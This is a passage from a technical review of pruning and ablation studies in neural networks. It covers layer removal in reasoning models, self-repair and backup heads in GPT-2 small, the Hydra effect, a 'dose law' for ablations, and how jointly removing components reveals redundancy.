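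Harder questions also showed larger drops when difficulty was measured in other ways, including by the number of answer options, but part of that result comes from reporting each drop as a fraction of the intact model's score. A model that falls from 70% to guessing on two-option questions loses 29% of its score, because guessing still earns 50%. A model that falls from 50% to guessing on four-option questions loses half. Harder questions would therefore show larger drops even if pruning completely destroyed the model's knowledge in both cases.

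In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues tested whether the small weights mattered for their values or only as spare capacity. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on several tasks. On the simpler tasks, they could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights at their original values without losing performance. Deleting small weights hurt performance, even when fine-tuning could make them nonzero again. So the original values contained useful information that this amount of training could not replace. Yin and colleagues suggest that there may be no single set of weights that can be removed without hurting performance on at least one task.

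### Layers that multiple-choice tests make look dispensable

Later studies repeated the comparison with whole layers. By 2025, several groups had reported that a language model could lose 20–30% of its layers and keep most of its accuracy on standard benchmarks, and many took this as evidence that layers are redundant. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested that conclusion on Qwen3-8B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers. As they removed layers, the model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, fell to nearly zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

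They also varied how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. The AIME24 scores below are averaged over three methods of choosing which layers to remove.

| Tokens allowed for reasoning | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

The model scored lower with two layers removed and 8,192 tokens than with one layer removed and 512 tokens. A test of thirty problems is noisy, and in two other experiments with the same nominal settings, the one-layer score at 8,192 tokens was 47.8% and 43.3%. The two-layer scores were 14.4% and 17.8%, so noise of this size can't explain the gap. Removing a single layer had less consistent effects. Qwen3-8B still improved with longer reasoning, and on graduate-level science questions it scored close to the original model or slightly above it, while the performance of a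 second model, s1.1-7B, dropped sharply.

The effect of pruning also depends on which layers are removed, which can't be seen in the averages. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models lightly at five learning rates. At the best rate for each, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of the 30 problems with two layers near its end removed, but only 6 with two middle layers removed. All the models' scores are inflated because the best rates were chosen using results on the same test, but the difference is large. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions helped more, although Wang and colleagues report that it did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

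Which layers seem unimportant can depend on the dataset used to rank them. ShortGPT ranks a layer as less important the more its output resembles its input on a calibration dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the three lowest-ranked layers were 20, 17 and 21 when the dataset was a collection of books, but 2, 3 and 1 when it was a set of mathematics problems. The choice of dataset mattered less for Llama 3.1 8B, whose ten lowest-ranked layers were the same on both datasets. Nine of those ten were also in the bottom ten when the calibration data came from AIME24.

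The subject matter could explain these results, since MMLU tests knowledge and AIME24 tests reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) kept the benchmark fixed and varied the scoring. It removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored their MMLU answers in three ways. Two of the methods compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed pieces of text, while the third has the model write an answer. Removing middle and deeper layers lowered scores substantially only when the model had to write an answer. The same removal can therefore look neutral or harmful on the same questions, depending on what the model has to produce.

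Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several language models, then fine-tuned the models on answers the intact versions had written, to see how much of the damage retraining could repair. Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice benchmarks, but 63.4% on tasks where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary. They also gave three models the most favourable training they could. They updated every weight on the training problems of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and tested the models on its separate test problems.

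| Model | Intact | A quarter of layers removed | After fine-tuning (best score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | not stated | 11.3% |

The halved models that Takeshita and colleagues tested on GSM8K had to write long solutions, which offer many chances to go wrong. Their errors might therefore come from a slight general deterioration that long answers magnify, rather than from losing something specific that the missing layers did. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with 200 arithmetic problems such as $(7 + 5) - 6$, whose answers are single digits. The model only had to give the right digit the highest probability, so errors could not build up over a long answer. Removing single layers from the middle of Llama still lowered its accuracy substantially. With a quarter of the layers removed, the average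 accuracy across three models was 29%, compared with 10% for guessing, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

The layers therefore contributed to arithmetic itself, not only to keeping a long answer on track. They may not specialise in arithmetic, since removing a layer also gives every later layer inputs unlike those it received in training. Shrestha and colleagues found that they could remove some early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, one at a time, with minimal effect on mathematics, coding and summarisation. They caution that their fine-tuning used modest computing resources, and do not claim that recovery is impossible.

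### Pruning for a chosen distribution

The dependence on data is useful to someone who wants a model to keep one skill and lose others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, deliberately pruned networks this way. They chose a narrow distribution $D_N$ and gave each component $c$ the score

$$s_c = \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_N}\big[L(f) - L(f_{-c})\big]\big|,$$

which is the size of the expected change in loss on $D_N$ when $c$ is ablated. They then deleted components in order, starting with the lowest score. A low score means that a component can go without affecting the chosen skill, and the hope is that deleting many such components will destroy the other skills.

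The clearest experiment by Michaud and colleagues uses an artificial task. Each input is a string of 24 bits. The first six are switches, and each selects three of the other 18 bits. The network has to determine whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The researchers trained networks on two families of problems. In the hardest problem of one family, the first three switches are on and select nine bits, and in the hardest problem of the other, the last three are on and select the other nine. They then pruned the networks to keep the ability to solve the first of these two problems and remove the ability to solve the second.

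Each problem type has 18 free bits and so only $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible inputs, which means one could check a pruned network on all of them. Michaud and colleagues estimated the scores from 2,000 inputs. They pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill with 1,000 steps of training. Often, they could also recover some of the unwanted skill, even though the two skills depend on different bits. The neurons that mattered for one skill evidently also contributed to the other. The amount of overlap varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

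First training the network on the wanted skill, with a penalty on the combined size of each neuron's weights, separated the wanted and unwanted skills more cleanly. The penalty pushed whole neurons towards zero and concentrated the wanted skill in the rest. After that, the unwanted skill could not be recovered at any level of pruning. Here, neurons scored low on $D_N$ because the penalty had removed whatever the wanted skill didn't need, not because of duplication.

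The scores were less informative in a language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B to predict Python code, using an approximation to $s_c$ because measuring it for every component would have taken too long. After moderate retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest approximate scores. They did not test this model, or a digit classifier they pruned, outside the narrow distribution, so we don't know which other skills the pruned models lost.

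### Does a component have a job outside its distribution?

A defender of the removal test can argue that functional equivalence is the wrong standard, because a component's job is only what it does on the inputs the network was trained for. Training shapes a component only through its effect on training inputs. An image classifier will also label a grid of random dots, but no neuron has the job of producing that label. A standard that covers every possible input would also make redundancy almost disappear. The earlier neurons $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ agree at 0 and 1 and differ at 2, but if the network only ever receives 0 and 1, it seems perverse to insist that they do different jobs. On this view, it is enough to show that two components rarely disagree on the distribution the network was trained for, and the $3/n$ bound can be used to show this.

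The usual experiment can miss a component that matters only for rare inputs, even if we reasonably define its function over a particular input distribution rather than every conceivable input. Suppose a component matters for one input in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on that input by 5 nats. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Even with unlimited data, the average loss would rise by only 0.00005 nats, which is within any ordinary tolerance. Researchers can address this by testing rare kinds of input separately, but they have to know which kinds to look for. If 3,000 inputs of one rare kind show no disagreement between the original and altered networks, the disagreement rate for that kind is at most about 0.1%.

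Hooker and colleagues provide some evidence about which inputs a removal affects. They showed 85 people 1,230 images. For about half of these, pruning had changed the most common predicted label. People judged that 59% of the changed images contained several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Such images may have no single right answer to preserve, which supports the defender. But 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as that between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others, and telling similar animals apart is part of what ImageNet trains a classifier to do.

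The layer-pruning results don't refute the definition either. Qwen3-8B's training prepared it to reason at length, so competition mathematics belongs to the distribution the defender has in mind. The mistake was to treat MMLU as a fair sample of that distribution. But it is hard to say what a fair sample would be for a language model, because its developers train it first on a huge collection of text and later on selected tasks, and people then use it for things the developers didn't anticipate at either stage.

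The defender's position is harder to maintain when a network's inputs drift after training. Hooker and colleagues also tested their classifiers on artificially degraded photographs. At 90% pruning, accuracy was about 5% lower than that of the unpruned networks on ordinary images, and 40% lower on images with added shot noise, the graininess that cameras produce in poor light. The defender can reply that handling noise was never the job of the missing weights, and that the unpruned networks coped with it by accident. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to put the pruned network in a camera that will work at night. They need to know what the removal will change, whether or not the change affects something that was the weights' job.

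A researcher who claims that a component is redundant should name the distribution it was tested on, and test again when the inputs change. For example, the claim "redundant on ordinary ImageNet photographs" does not cover photographs taken at night.

Removing a component from a model that writes text can itself cause the model's inputs to drift away from the test data, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. Up to the first changed token, the ablated model has the same input as the intact model would have had, so a test on the intact model's text still applies. After that, the input includes the ablated model's changed text. When Wang and colleagues removed one layer from s1.1-7B and gave it a problem about prime numbers, the model correctly observed that 17 divides 83,521 − 17, then repeated this again and again. The question came from an ordinary competition,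 but after a few repetitions the layers were processing text that the intact model would have been unlikely to write.

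## When the rest of the network responds to the removal

Removing a component changes the input to later components, which may then change their output. Measuring only the loss can't show whether this happened. If the loss stays the same, a later component may have been doing the same job all along, or it may have started only after the removal. It may also have been counteracting the removed component, and then stopped.

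### Three histories behind one result

Three small networks show the difference. Each uses the earlier toy task, in which the target is the input $x$ (0 or 1), and has $A = x$. Setting $A$ to zero leaves each network's output unchanged.

- The duplicate network is the earlier saturated duplicate, with output $\min(1, A + B)$ and $B = x$.
- The backup network is the earlier backup, with output $A + C$ and $C = x(1 - A)$.
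- In the opponent network, the output is $A + B + N$ with $B = x$ and $N = -A$. $N$ cancels whatever $A$ writes, and stops when $A$ stops.

The opponent network resembles the earlier cancelling pair, but in that pair $A'$ did not depend on $A$, so removing $A$ alone left $A'$ lowering the output. In the opponent network, $A$ and $N$ always add up to zero, so $A$ could be removed without changing the loss, whatever $B$ computed.

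The table gives the values for $x = 1$.

| Network | Second component | Its output, intact | Its output without $A$ | Network output without $A$, second component frozen at its intact value | Network output if only the second component is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | $C$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent | $N$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

$C$ and $N$ both rise by 1 when $A$ is removed, so a researcher can't tell the backup from the opponent from the change alone, but can by comparing their outputs in the intact network. Freezing the second component distinguishes the duplicate, $B$, from the other two. Only $B$ was already performing $A$'s function before the removal, so it keeps the output at 1 without having to respond.

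### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first known case in a language model while studying how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

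The researchers traced the last step mainly to three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers. These heads attend mostly to the right name and copy it to the output, whatever the name is. When the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The three name movers are therefore good candidates for duplicates that are all active at once on this task.

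The researchers then ablated all three, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had slightly favoured the right name before, were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these as backup name movers. Four attended and copied much as the name movers do, but the others behaved differently. Two, for example, attended equally to both names and copied both.

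Some of the recovery came from two heads that were not backups, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer). These heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, normally reduce the model's preference for the right name. After the ablation they reduced it less, and 10.7 even began to increase it. The 5% figure therefore combines larger contributions from the backups with weaker opposition from these two heads.

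Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### Direct and total effects

To measure how much the rest of a network compensates, one needs to separate what a component writes to the output from everything that follows when it is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) did this with two quantities from causal analysis. Let $y$ be the logit of the token that the intact model considers most likely. The *total effect* of ablating component $c$ is the change in $y$ when all later components respond as they normally would. The *direct effect* is the change when every other component stays at its intact value:

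$$\mathrm{TE}(c) = y(c \text{ replaced}) - y(\text{intact}),$$
$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = y(c \text{ replaced, all others frozen}) - y(\text{intact}).$$

The usual ablation test measures the total effect. If a layer adds 2 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, the direct effect is −2, the total effect is −0.6, and later components have restored 1.4, or 70%. Ablating $A$ has a total effect of zero in all three toy networks, but when $x = 1$ its direct effect is 0 with the duplicate and −1 with the backup or the opponent.

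The researchers, at Google DeepMind, applied this to a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

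The paper also reports an effect called erasure, in which late blocks of neurons tended to lower the logit of the model's preferred token. When an attention layer that supported that token was ablated, these blocks lowered the logit less. The relative importance of the two kinds of response varied with depth. Compensation was most predictable for attention layer 23, where the layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers restored. Almost all of the restoration in this case, the best documented in the paper, came from reduced erasure.

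For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. These ablations therefore still did harm, but much less than the direct effects would suggest. The model was also trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2. The paper describes the Hydra effect as an apparent waste of parameters, since nobody deletes layers in ordinary use. It suggests that training might sometimes break a component by accident and so favor networks that still work when this happens, but calls this a conjecture.

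### An opponent with a job of its own

A head that opposes the others' prediction can still be useful in the intact network. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, the stronger of the two negative name movers, on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This suppression reduces the model's loss on average.

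The weights support this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attends to a token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

In the task with two names, the name movers copy the right name and head 10.7 suppresses it, because it suppresses confident copying in general. If the name movers are ablated, there is much less for it to suppress. To measure the consequences, McDougall and colleagues recorded the contribution of every later head to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). Head $c$'s share of the self-repair is

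$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads accounted for 39%. Part of the apparent replacement for the name movers is therefore the absence of the negative heads' response to them, since the negative heads neither copied the right name in the intact model nor served as backups for copying it.

Backup heads and negative heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways. When the name movers copy a name, a negative head attends to that name more and lowers its logit, while a backup head attends to it less. A backup head raises the logit of whatever name it attends to, so ablating the name movers increases its contribution. The two kinds of head also seem to use different information. McDougall and colleagues removed the one direction in the name movers' signal that directly raises the right name's logit. This had little effect on most of the backup heads, so they must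 be responding to something else in the signal.

Head 11.10 also partly backs up head 10.7. When 10.7 suppresses a token, later layers predict it less strongly, so 11.10 has less to suppress. Without 10.7, the token remains a strong prediction and 11.10 suppresses it more. In this case, the replacement head also suppresses tokens in the intact network, but it acts on whatever prediction remains after the earlier head.

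### Self-repair on ordinary text

These studies used a single task or a set of factual prompts, or removed entire layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in seven models as the models processed general text. They defined self-repair as the total change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

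Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads, especially on the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. But it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. The rest of the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes raised the correct token's logit above its level before the ablation. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect on a token did not predict how much the logit would fall. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

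One source of self-repair needs neither a backup nor an opponent. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

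Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$, so the network recovers 0.19 of the 0.5. This recovery comes from scaling up everything left in the stream by 2%, without any other component taking over.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, in three ways and measured the ratio on the tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they substituted the head's output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. The choice of replacement value can therefore create apparent compensation as well as apparent damage.

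Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution at around 30%, which they call directional rather than precise. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, limited to between 0 and 100% on each token, but they also describe it as a share of self-repair. The two shares differ whenever repair is incomplete. For example, if later changes restore half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

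Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that normally oppose a head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net effect is $0.3x$. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call this anti-erasure. Among the 11,008 neurons in the last block of Llama-7B, the most active neuron of this kind restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

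They did not give an overall share for anti-erasure, because small changes to the experiment could alter it considerably. Many other neurons changed slightly, and these changes partly cancelled out. The neurons involved also varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the ten that restored the most for more than 16% of the tokens examined. A neuron that compensates for a head in one sentence may therefore not do so in another.

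Rushing and Nanda also speculated about how backups could arise. Several heads in successive layers might be able to do the same task, with the earliest one doing it and leaving a signal that it is finished. If a researcher ablates that head, the task would remain unfinished, and a later head that is inactive in the intact network would do it instead.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that self-repair has a single explanation. They claim that each later component already responds to the ablated component at a fixed rate in the intact network, and that the ablation reveals this relationship by changing the signal. On this account, the later components do not switch on in response to damage.

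Deleting a component gives only one measurement of the altered network, which is not enough to tell whether the network responds abruptly or gradually. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the disturbance. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it claimed, and they kept only pairs that a model judged correctly. They scored each judgment by its margin, which is the average logit across spellings of the right answer minus the average across spellings of the wrong answer.

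In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the verdict. Swapping their values with those from the partner statement cut the combined margin for the two statements by 53 to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a core neuron has the value $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \quad \Delta = a' - a,$$

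where $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it is halfway between the two statements and so doesn't distinguish them, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, doses of 1, 0 and −1 correspond to values of 6, 4 and 2. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full reversal. For the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it.

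Replacing a neuron's value with its dataset average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the average is 4.5 and the neuron has the values 4.1 and 3.9 on a pair of statements. Inserting the average is a dose of 5 for the first statement, because 4.5 is five times as far from the pair's midpoint of 4.0 as 4.1 is. The same ablation therefore disturbs different inputs by different amounts, which might explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found.

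To measure a later component, the researchers first set the core to a given dose. They then replaced the later component's value with its value on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in the mirror-image way. The resulting fall in the margin is the component's contribution $E$. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. According to their law, for doses between −1 and 1,

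$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed slope, and "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. Each component has one slope but separate "own" values for true and false statements. Components with a negative slope are *counterweights*, which support the verdict less as the core supports it more, and those with a positive slope are *relays*, which pass on the core's signal.

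One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 has a slope of −0.727 and an "own" value of −0.332 on true statements. The fitted line gives it a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core's signal is removed (a dose of 0), and +0.40 when the signal is reversed (a dose of −1). A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would record the 0.73 increase as self-repair. But the neuron still opposes the right answer after the removal, and favours it only when the signal is reversed.

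### How well the dose law fits

The later components in the study are mostly single neurons, along with some directions in the weights of attention heads and neuron blocks. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose components that raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

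The researchers describe these 68 components as following the law, but a reliable slope shows only that a component responds, not that its response is linear. A better test of linearity is whether lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predict the contributions at ½ and −½, which the researchers measured afterwards. The share of variation in these new measurements that the lines explained (the out-of-sample $R^2$) ranged from 65% in Mistral to 91% in Llama. These figures give the most weight to components with large responses, and one Mistral neuron among the 68 had an $R^2$ of about zero.

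Joining the measured points on either side of each new dose cut the prediction error, measured by chi-squared, to about a quarter of the straight line's, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response that is close to a line, but gives no reason to prefer the line to other smooth curves. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

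A component could also switch on abruptly for each pair of statements even though its average response is smooth. If it switches on at a different dose for each pair, and those doses are spread evenly between −1 and 1, its average contribution across many pairs is a straight line. The held-out test can't rule this out because it used averages for each component, dose and class of statement. Researchers would have to plot the response for each pair separately.

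The weights provide further evidence that the connections exist before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector a core neuron writes to the residual stream aligns with the weights a later component uses to read from the stream. Across the 81 components, the strength of this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 in individual models.

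That is good evidence that the slopes reflect fixed connections in the model. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it correlates about as well with a component's contribution in the intact model. It also can't rule out backups, because a backup must be connected to the core to respond when the core is removed. In the toy network, for example, $C$ reads $A$ as directly as $N$ does.

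### A counterweight need not be an opponent

The backup and opponent networks follow the dose law exactly, which reveals an ambiguity in the word "counterweight". Take the margin to be the output when $x = 1$ and minus the output when $x = 0$, and treat $A$ as the core. Applying the procedure to the backup $C$ and the opponent $N$ gives these contributions, which are the same for both inputs:

| Component | Dose 1 (intact) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 | Own | Slope $\gamma$ |
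|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup $C$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Opponent $N$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both responses are straight lines with negative slopes, so both components count as counterweights. But $C$ contributes nothing in the intact network and gradually takes over as $A$'s signal weakens, so it never opposes the right answer. The slope alone can't distinguish the two components, so we also need the contribution at a dose of 1, which is $\text{own} + \gamma$.

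Ahmad and colleagues measured this for the true-or-false task. In the four intact models, the counterweights they highlight all opposed the correct verdict, but they describe some of the other components as inert. An inert component that begins to support the correct verdict as the core weakens is a silent backup, even if it responds at a fixed rate.

The paper's second test, on GPT-2 small and the task with two names, shows the difference more clearly. The core was two of the three name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, and ten of the examined heads were in later layers. Seven of those ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. The paper concludes that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

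One of the seven is 10.0, the third name mover. Wang and colleagues found that this head supports the right name in the intact model, so it can't be an opponent in the sense that $N$ is. Its negative slope means that it supports the name less when the other two name movers are active. Much the same may be true of the backup heads that already favoured the right name slightly before the ablation. McDougall and colleagues found that name movers draw the backups' attention away from names, which would explain such a slope. The ablation would then increase these heads' existing support for the right name by removing the name movers' suppression of it.

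Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has the steepest slope at −0.886, and the next steepest is −0.127. The law therefore works best where earlier researchers had already identified an opposing head. It is less informative about the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. Ahmad and colleagues excluded one because it is in the same layer as the core. Two others had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, and the fourth had a slope of −0.018.

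Those heads could still be backups. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues left head 10.0 free to respond, so the other heads may have had less to compensate for. The results also depend on how one fits the lines. With the reference convention the researchers used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads passed, although predictions at the held-out doses were less accurate.

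Only head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a clearly curved response. It responds to the name movers largely through 10.7. When the researchers set 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. A component's apparent response to an ablation can therefore depend on which other components are still free to respond.

### Where the accounts still conflict

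The components that Ahmad and colleagues tested usually responded gradually to changes in an earlier component. This is good evidence against one simple picture of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* illustrated self-repair with a component that outputs nothing when the earlier component has its normal value and takes over completely when it has any other value. But any smooth response looks like a straight line over a narrow enough range, so two components that both respond linearly may still work in different ways. For example, negative heads suppress a name they attend to and backup heads copy it, yet both can have a negative slope. Self-repair could therefore have several mechanisms, as Rushing and Nanda claim, even if many of them produce a nearly linear response.

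The studies also differ on LayerNorm's role. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues estimate that its rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text, which tends to shrink the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron's activation towards its value on a closely matched statement, which need not shrink the stream. They also measured later components by their total effect on the verdict, while Rushing and Nanda measured direct effects. Nobody has yet shown that the 4.5% estimate holds for ordinary deletions on ordinary text.

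It is also unclear how far the dose law extends. The main results come from one kind of question, with the answer read from a single token. The researchers looked for components with recognisable truth-related effects, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes that selection, not the models as a whole. A generated answer has no obvious partner from which to calculate a dose, and the researchers leave open whether the law applies to such tasks.

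A component's label depends on the task. Head 10.7 is an opponent of the correct answer when GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, but on ordinary text it mainly prevents mistaken copying. Similarly, a head that is inactive on sentences about Mary and John may be active on others.

An experiment that combined these methods could settle much of the disagreement about GPT-2's backup heads. Researchers would start from the intact model, remove all three name movers together by increasing amounts, and record each later head's contribution on each sentence. A head whose contribution began near zero and rose, whether gradually or all at once, would be a backup. One that began below zero would be an opponent. A head that supported the right name throughout, and whose output did not change, would be the best candidate for a duplicate. The researchers would also have to hold the LayerNorm factor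 fixed, because otherwise every head's contribution could grow even if no head's output changed.

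## Removing several components together

Removing one component at a time can't show whether another would compensate for it. One way to test this is to remove both and check whether the loss rises by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

### The interaction between two components

Let $\Delta(A)$ be the rise in loss from ablating $A$, and $\Delta(A, B)$ the rise from ablating $A$ and $B$ together. Their interaction is

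$$J = \Delta(A, B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

If $J$ is zero, the two effects add up. If it is positive, removing both components raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate rises, and if it is negative, by less. The table gives $J$ for the earlier toy networks, with zero as the replacement value. The last column is calculated in the same way, but uses the fall in the network's output when every input is 1 instead of the rise in loss.

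| Network | First alone | Second alone | Both | $J$ | Interaction in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert $A$, with $B$ doing the work | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated duplicates $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $A$ and its silent backup $C$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shared load, $A$ and $B$ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $A$ and its opponent $N$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
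| Different jobs, $A = x_1$ and $B = x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing $A$ alone is harmless in four of these networks. Among them, $J$ is zero for the inert component and negative for the opponent, because removing $N$ does harm only when $A$ is present for it to cancel. $J$ is 0.5 for both the duplicates and the backup, so joint ablation reveals a dependence that single ablations missed but doesn't show whether the components are duplicates or one is a backup for the other.

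The last row is more worrying, because two components with different jobs also get 0.5. The cause is the squared error, which penalises one error of 2 twice as heavily as two errors of 1. Suppose the outputs of two components simply add, and they contribute $a$ and $b$ on a given input. If the intact network's error is $e$, then

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[(e-a-b)^2 - (e-a)^2 - (e-b)^2 + e^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab].$$

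Here $J$ only measures whether the two contributions tend to be large and have the same sign on the same inputs. This also explains the 0.25 in the shared-load network, where neither component changes when the other is removed. Measuring the output avoids this problem but gives the backup and the opponent the same value, so it helps to look at both columns.

### Reading a pair as a logic gate

A positive interaction in the output often means that the pair works like an OR gate, so the network keeps its output as long as $A$ or $B$ is present. In an AND gate, such as a network whose output is $A \times B$ with $A = B = x$, removing either component destroys the output, and removing the other as well does no further harm. The loss rises by 0.5 whether $A$, $B$ or both are removed, so $J = -0.5$.

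Treating each pair of components as a logic gate explains why duplicates and backups get the same score. The duplicate network outputs $\min(1, A + B)$ and the backup network outputs $A + x(1 - A)$, and both compute OR when their inputs are 0 or 1. The duplicate network prevents double counting with a cap after both components, while the backup network uses a switch inside the backup component, $C$. Joint ablation turns the gate's inputs on and off, which doesn't reveal where the switching takes place.

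Two components can act like the inputs to an OR gate while doing different jobs. An image classifier might have one component that detects the shape of a cat's ears and another that detects the texture of its fur. If either is enough to recognise the cats in the test images, removing both does far more harm than removing each one separately.

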